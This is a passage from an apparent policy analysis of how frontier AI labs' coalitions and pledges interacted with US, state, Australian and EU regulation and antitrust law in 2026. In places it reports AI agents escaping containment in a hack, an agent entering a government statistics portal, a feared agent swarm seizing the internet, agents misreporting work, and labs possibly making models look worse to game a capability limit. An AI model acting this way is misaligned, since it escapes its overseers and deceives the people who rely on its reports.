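Trump's officials kept consulting the labs. In May 2026, the White House invited executives to watch Trump sign an order under which labs could choose to give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before release. He called off the signing that day and said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had each spoken to the president beforehand. Musk and Meta said that the president spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg only after making his decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

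The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Sacks, an influential opponent of regulation, had reportedly raised concerns that the voluntary reviews could one day become mandatory.

Trump signed a weaker version of the AI executive order on 2 June. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the order cut the government's access to at most 30 days and gave companies significant influence over which models it would cover. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the labs by early July.

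The labs did not always get their way. In June, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reports that both companies considered these demands excessive. Industry leaders complained that the administration was making up its policy case by case.

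Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an alternative, an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission as FINRA does. The plan broadly resembled one Demis Hassabis had just published, which Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Musk had praised. Officials later circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the order stalled in August.

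李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. The three companies' plan for SAFA is partly a response to that advice.

The stalled order suggests that an executive's own access to Trump can matter more than a coalition's agreed position. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all founders of the Frontier Model Forum, wanted a federally backed body, but the order stalled when Meta, a fellow member, and Nvidia, which is outside the Forum, objected. This account comes from anonymous sources, and the approaching midterm elections gave the White House another reason to wait.

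The episode also complicates the claim that labs form coalitions to avoid regulation. Three labs asked for a public supervisor, though one whose standards the industry would help write. They were then invited to write the first draft of the standards by themselves, which a company might value even more.

### What Congress did on the day of the accord

House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Speaking to reporters afterwards, he praised the companies' commitments and promised that Congress would keep deliberating, but did not commit to any bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When reporters asked Trump why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

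The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Labs would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

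Cruz's stated objections were that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that federal standards should also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working with two other senators on his own bill on catastrophic risks. Although the timing alone makes it look as if the pledge forestalled a law, Roll Call's report does not quote him citing the accord.

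Johnson also held this position before the accord. In March 2026 he urged the government to resist "the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*), though he wanted a single national framework in place of differing state laws. On 13 September, two weeks before the signing, he said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The accord gave him a reason to cite, but he would probably have declined to legislate that day even without it.

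In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson gave another reason for the lack of legislation. A House task force had spent most of 2024 working on principles and possible laws, but he said that advances at the labs had since made much of that work obsolete. Legislators in this position depend on the labs for expertise, whether or not the labs belong to a coalition.

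Some senators were less willing to rely on the companies. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous share offerings would put safety before their value to investors. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called that day for mandatory testing before release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had joined nearly every major arrangement among frontier labs when its dispute with the Pentagon began. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

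On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

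In August, a federal judge in California set aside one of Anthropic's two supply chain risk designations. The judge also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public comments (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

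The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). So a reputation for good faith, which coalitions are supposed to help build, made no difference to the result. The reasoning could also affect other labs, because any lab that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might be said to manipulate it in the same sense, and the accord expects labs to have controls that stop their models from hacking.

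Dario Amodei signed the accord beside Trump four days after the ruling. Even if signing improved Anthropic's standing, the administration still urged the full appeals court on 18 November to refuse the company's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Anthropic may still win. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

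The limits on military use were Anthropic's own policy, and no coalition had promised to defend them. The case is therefore a fair test of whether membership brings general goodwill, but not of whether the government would respect a safeguard that all the labs had adopted together.

### California and OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November, seven weeks after the company signed the accord. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying the hack "was only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press.

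Both legal grounds are far older than frontier AI. SB 53 did not cover the hack, so a state that had relied only on its new AI law might have had no case. Bonta also used OpenAI's public assurances against it, alleging that the company had claimed to run its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. That may be true, but the joint bodies and pledges did not protect it from being singled out. A group of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, had already demanded explanations from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

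Federal officials may not be as relaxed as Trump's remarks suggest. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, reported that on 30 September, the day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contain their agents and report incidents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the White House lunch.

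These disputes show that joining a coalition does not earn a lab a government's trust in general, since officials who welcomed the labs as advisers still punished or investigated them when their interests diverged. Membership may still have helped. A government might have treated a lab with no record of cooperation more harshly, and nobody can observe the investigations that officials chose not to open.

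### How promises became law

The states provide the best evidence that voluntary action can lead to binding rules. The table pairs the labs' joint promises with similar legal duties, including some that governments have only proposed.

| Promise | Joint pledge | Legal version |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California requires large developers to publish and follow one; New York has a similar rule; Australia plans one |
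| Report on major new models | White House, 2023 | California requires a report by the time a new frontier model is released |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House, 2023 | California requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures them |
| Share information about dangers with governments | White House, 2023 | California sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents and New York 72 hours; Australia plans "rapid" notification |
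| Let outsiders test models or controls | White House, 2023 | Illinois requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028; Australia plans independent evaluation of models |
| Stop if a risk is intolerable | Seoul, 2024 | No equivalent in SB 53 |

Writing the promises into law can remove some of the vagueness that made them easy to evade. SB 53's deadline for model reports, for example, leaves less room for a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

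California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. Connecticut's law is narrower, covering whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to a summary by the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam. The Illinois audits go beyond anything in California's law.

Trump's administration has tried to limit such laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a proposed federal bar on state AI laws. In December, Trump instead issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with federal policy, according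 to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 came into force in January 2026.

California's lawmakers had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves out all three requirements and mostly requires companies to do what they had already promised.

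### Australia's route to the same duties

Australia decided to legislate because voluntary disclosure had failed. On 10 November 2026, the government announced its plan for mandatory protections and released the recommendations of its review into how OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and accepted all 18 recommendations. These include considering both compulsory deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour by AI models and changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

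Yet the planned duties are much the same as the pledges the labs wrote for themselves, even though the government had lost patience with one lab's voluntary conduct. According to Piper Alderman, frontier labs would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A parliamentary committee had recommended each of these duties in a letter of 12 October. The government has not decided which companies the law will cover or when it will start.

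The committee also suggested that when a lab volunteers information about an incident, there should be limits on how officials can use it in later enforcement action against the lab. The government has agreed to explore the idea. This protection might have encouraged OpenAI to write to Canberra sooner. It would also make a case like California's harder to bring, because Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own reports.

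### Europe's voluntary code

The European Union combined a voluntary pledge with a legal duty from the start. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties applied from August 2025, and the act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

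The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the act either way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta has signed the Seoul commitments and the accord, neither of which gives a regulator a way to check its conduct. Its refusal could mean that it promises safety only when nobody can enforce the promise, or that it sincerely objects to the code's copyright rules, which the other pledges do not contain.

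A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give a company immunity if it breaks the law.

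This arrangement solves a problem that the American coalitions have not, because the regulator supplies what Potoski and Prakash call a club good. Signatories to the code's safety chapter also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, a version of the Seoul promise that SB 53 lacks. The labs still set many of their own thresholds, but they must explain them to an authority that can demand documents and impose fines.

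The code is weaker evidence on whether voluntary promises lead to law, because European lawmakers passed the act first and provided in it for codes of practice.

### Delay or first draft

Critics say that pledges have delayed regulation, while supporters say that they have given lawmakers a first draft of it. The lack of a federal AI law is weak evidence for the critics, because Congress can fail to legislate even without industry pledges. It has debated a general privacy law for many years without passing one.

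Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the pledges delay legislation. The observer puts the chance that Congress would have passed a frontier AI law by now at 5 per cent if the pledges cause delay and 10 per cent if they do not. Seeing no law then raises the observer's estimate that the pledges cause delay only from 50 to 51 per cent, because Congress would most likely have failed to act either way.

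Better evidence would come from legislators who supported a bill, then dropped it and cited a new pledge as the reason. Johnson cited the accord but had not supported a bill. Senator Thom Tillis came closer on the day of the signing, when he told reporters that working out what rules the industry would impose on itself was part of getting the process started. But he was describing a first step towards regulation, so supporters of pledges could quote him too.

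The case that pledges shaped the law is stronger because it rests on the content of the laws as well as their timing. Biden's order listed the same dangers as the pledge, in the same sequence, and California's legislators acknowledged the companies' frameworks in SB 53. Similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can come from a common source. The first version of SB 1047, which would have required a written safety protocol, dates from February 2024, three months before the companies promised frameworks at Seoul. Anthropic's first framework came even earlier, so companies and legislators seem to have borrowed from each other.

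Even if a law clearly copies the labs' frameworks, that does not show that the public got more regulation than it would have otherwise. Without those frameworks as a model, California might have passed nothing after the veto of SB 1047, or it might have passed a stricter bill. The pledges could have both helped a weaker law pass and reduced the pressure for a stronger one.

Legislators in Washington and Sacramento faced the same labs and the same pledges, but only those in Sacramento legislated. The pledges were therefore not enough to prevent legislation or to produce it, and local politics must explain much of the difference.

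If Congress turns the accord's four steps into law, as the accord allows, and leaves states free to demand more, the accord will have added a national minimum. But Johnson and Cruz both want federal rules to address the differences among state laws. If Congress enacted the four steps and overrode the states, labs could be freed from existing duties, including California's reporting deadlines and the Illinois audits.

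## Safety cooperation or commercial advantage

A federal law that copied the accord's four steps and cancelled stricter state rules would benefit the companies that signed it. Many critics think coalitions exist to produce outcomes like this. In their account, the labs gain at every stage, whether or not anyone is safer. First, a few rich labs promise safeguards they mostly already have, and cite those promises when a law looks likely. If a law comes anyway, they help write it around their own practices, which newcomers cannot afford to copy. Then they ask for permission to agree among themselves how fast the technology should advance.

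If the critics are right, we would expect coalition members to oppose laws that would enforce their pledges, and their rivals to bear much of the cost of any rules. We would also expect competitors and customers to have little say, and the pledges to require nothing new.

### How the labs lobbied

California's SB 1047, debated in the summer of 2024, would have turned a version of the labs' new Seoul promise into law by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed at Seoul, but all three opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety, but the federal bills it endorsed that summer dealt with research, education and voluntary testing. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose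 company xAI had also signed at Seoul, supported the bill.

A lab could object in good faith to how SB 1047 defined an unreasonable risk. Labs had less reason to object to SB 53, which mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

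In March 2025, OpenAI had also proposed that the Trump administration shield developers from state laws on frontier safety if they voluntarily cooperated with federal testing. This is close to a textbook case of forestalling binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly fought the attempt that year to bar state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. He now wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by thezvi.

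The main federal proposal, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would override some state laws but impose new duties in exchange. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that for three years it would displace state laws on how developers build models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The part on catastrophic risk, now a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, would require labs to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A lab that backs this bill is accepting real constraints, even if it also hopes to avoid California's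 law.

Election spending is harder to explain as a disagreement over drafting. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes a "patchwork" of state AI laws. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI, had therefore helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that resembles the labs' own promises. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees to support state candidates who favour light regulation.

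In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards. Members of the coalitions are therefore funding opposing sides on AI regulation. OpenAI's and Meta's conduct in 2024 and 2025 fits well with the theory that labs use coalitions to forestall regulation, and Anthropic's does not. However, a company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals would also fund candidates who favour it.

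### Costs for smaller competitors

Aidan Gomez of Cohere bases his charge of a "cartel" partly on the history of bond rating. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he writes that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status in 1975 without publishing criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official raters, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. SAFA's plan to certify auditors whom the labs would then pay carries a similar danger. The accord avoids this danger by letting a lab hire any auditor it likes, though that creates other problems.

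Gomez has a competitor's interest in this argument. Cohere's safety framework came last in the SaferAI study, so strict standards might burden Cohere more than most labs, even if the standards were fair.

Outside evaluation can be expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 40 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, though a smaller lab would need fewer evaluators. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic gains an advantage from this only if the state makes its rivals do the same, which is what Amodei wants.

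The laws under discussion reduce this danger by leaving small companies out. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the federal draft, like SB 53, put its duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly urged lower hurdles for small companies that do not work at the frontier. A start-up could still face a sudden increase in its duties when its revenue reached the threshold.

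Developers of open models worry that safety rules will favour closed ones. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* treats this as a restriction on open models that would protect established companies. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot monitor how they use it or switch it off. A test that gave credit for monitoring would therefore favour closed models such as Anthropic's. That might be justified, since a dangerous model is a greater risk if nobody can recall it. Demis Hassabis proposed including "open-source representatives" on the staff of his standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, but the plan for SAFA does not yet guarantee them a vote.

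FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson shares Gomez's suspicion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A "moat" is anything that keeps competitors away from an established business. A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, the coalitions operating since 2023 had not yet kept rivals out. The complaints about rivals' costs are mostly forecasts about SAFA and about laws Congress has not passed.

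### What rivals may lawfully agree

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The government would not have to join the labs' discussions, he wrote, but it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which no earlier coalition had needed.

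His difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for the public.

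| What the labs might do together | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about attacks and flaws | Low risk; a 2014 federal statement covers similar sharing on cybersecurity |
| Carry out safety research | A 1984 law makes courts weigh the benefits, and limits damages if the partners notify the government |
| Write a testing standard that each lab may adopt or ignore | Usually lawful if the process is open and does not shut out rivals |
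| Agree to delay models or cap their capabilities | High risk, because a court could see it as a limit on output or innovation |

Most objections to a waiver concern the upper rows of the table. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a specific concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Labs probably don't need a waiver for such talks. But Amodei also wanted limits on pace, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* supports him on this point, finding that existing protections only partly cover such agreements.

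The lack of official guidance makes his request more reasonable. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" to let them coordinate a slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

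Within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on Amodei's essay, his rivals' replies and Lehane's statement that the three labs had already been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's admission that he needed a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

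The plaintiffs object that subscribers will get less for their money and that competitors should not be allowed to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous, which is nearly the argument that defeated the engineers in 1978. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove an agreement, and four executives who each praise a slowdown in public may not have promised one another anything.

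An older case supports the suspicion of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled. Amodei wants to slow the capabilities that make safeguards necessary, not the safeguards themselves, so a waiver would have to be worded to permit only that kind of agreement.

### People outside the room

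Some members of the Frontier Model Forum partly own other members. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral. These members can therefore profit from another member's success, unlike an outsider such as Cohere.

Membership can also bring a commercial advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of companies exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic had a sound reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public, but companies outside the group went without the best available tool for finding their own flaws.

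Chinese developers have the least influence. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China but also to deny it advanced chips, so Chinese labs have reason to see the plan as an attempt to keep them behind.

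The banks, hospitals and factories that use AI models have no seat in the labs' coalitions either. The Deployer Council, a group of companies that use AI, launched in November 2026. Business customers could become a useful counterweight to the labs, because they suffer when a model fails and can switch to another supplier. But they would represent the public poorly, since a bank may care a great deal about an agent that misreports its work and very little about a model that helps somebody else build a weapon.

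### Old practices and new promises

Much of the accord describes what the leading labs already did. They had internal controls and tested models before release, often with outside help. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024. For these companies, the accord's main effect may be to present existing work as a concession to the president.

Even if the pledge changes nothing at the most careful lab, it can still matter at labs with weaker safety practices, which would have to do more to meet it. Most published frameworks had scored zero on internal audit in the SaferAI study, so, judging by those documents, a team that checks whether controls work would be new for several companies. The panel gave xAI an F for safety two months before the company promised to hire an external auditor.

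Anthropic was the first to commit to giving outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI followed. thezvi praises both commitments but says that neither company has delivered the full access, because evaluators would see valuable trade secrets. He also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he fears that labs will give regulators one account of their safeguards and use another for real decisions.

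### Labs that ask for binding rules

Amodei's requests for regulation are the strongest evidence against the claim that labs cooperate to avoid it. He asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack became public, he called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Trump was then asking only for voluntary reviews, so Anthropic had little federal regulation to head off.

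Amodei's September essay gave two reasons to go further. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the hack showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. The case for slowing down depends more on whether the labs would use the time well than on his timeline. Amodei argues that they now could, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study deception and other failures directly.

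He also responded to the fear that voluntary standards would replace a law. He wrote that because legislation takes time, companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for that law on 30 November:

- Labs would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
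- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with employee-like access.
- A lab would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Regulators could stop a lab from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards.

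Evaluators inside the labs matter most for the waiting period, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether a lab was keeping to it. Amodei's September idea of an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement had the same problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responded by citing the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Without evaluators inside, a lab could therefore ignore the waiting period undetected while others observed it.

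Several details of Amodei's plan count against the view that he wrote it for Anthropic's benefit. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

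Other details suit Anthropic better. He rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and the permanent ban on superintelligence that two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, want would cost the company far more. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to impose, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. A cynic would say that Anthropic wants the longer delay only if its rivals must share it, but a sincere company would behave the same way if it feared that waiting alone would give the lead to a less careful rival.

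Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Rivals did not have to match this, so it cannot have raised their costs.

The labs' employees had asked for government action before Amodei's first pacing essay. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI company employees own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost the signatories money. They also know more than outsiders about how the labs work. However, the signatories were self-selected, and the letter does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed. It is better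 evidence that the concern is sincere than that any particular remedy would work.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November, OpenAI, through its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability levels that none would pass until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, according to Asianet Newsable.

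Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

Labs could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity, measured on the same text, until they had met a safety milestone. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, when it predicts each token, and more computing power and better data usually lower it. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely options each time. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity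 of 1.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This could make a model much better at writing software, or at hacking, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit would also give labs an unusual reason to make their models look worse, for example by training a finished model in a way that spoiled its predictions but left its other skills intact.

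Sceptics can find commercial motives on both sides. Pachocki's proposal came about a week after California sued OpenAI, when the company badly needed to look responsible, and it asked for an agreement between labs, not a law. Anthropic might prefer a measure that leaves it more room to advance. Still, the two companies were publicly arguing over how to restrain themselves, and Anthropic gave its main rival technical figures it could have kept secret. An antitrust lawyer might find those figures less reassuring, because cartel members also need a way to check that nobody is cheating.

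### A charge that fits every answer

David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for a regulator serving the industry it is meant to control. In September, Trump had asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century earlier that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

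Stigler's theory is a good reason to be suspicious. But if critics treat a lab's opposition to a law as proof that it wants to avoid rules, and its support as proof that it wants to write them, nothing the lab does can count in its favour. To make the charge testable, critics have to predict which laws a self-interested lab would support.

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to want regulatory capture or safety. Either kind of lab might well support a frontier AI law, so support alone should hardly change the observer's mind. But suppose the law exempts small companies, keeps the lab liable and lets states pass stricter rules. If 20 per cent of labs that want capture would support such a law, compared with 60 per cent of labs that want safety, the lab's support should lower the observer's estimate of capture from 50 to 25 per cent. The estimate should rise again if the lab's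 lobbyists later trade those clauses away.

A lab that supports pacing only to protect its lead should lose interest if it falls behind. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But Amodei first asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, which is some evidence that protecting a lead was not its only motive. Whether pacing favors the leader also depends on the rule. A general freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, but a waiting period for only the most powerful models would slow the leader and let others catch up.

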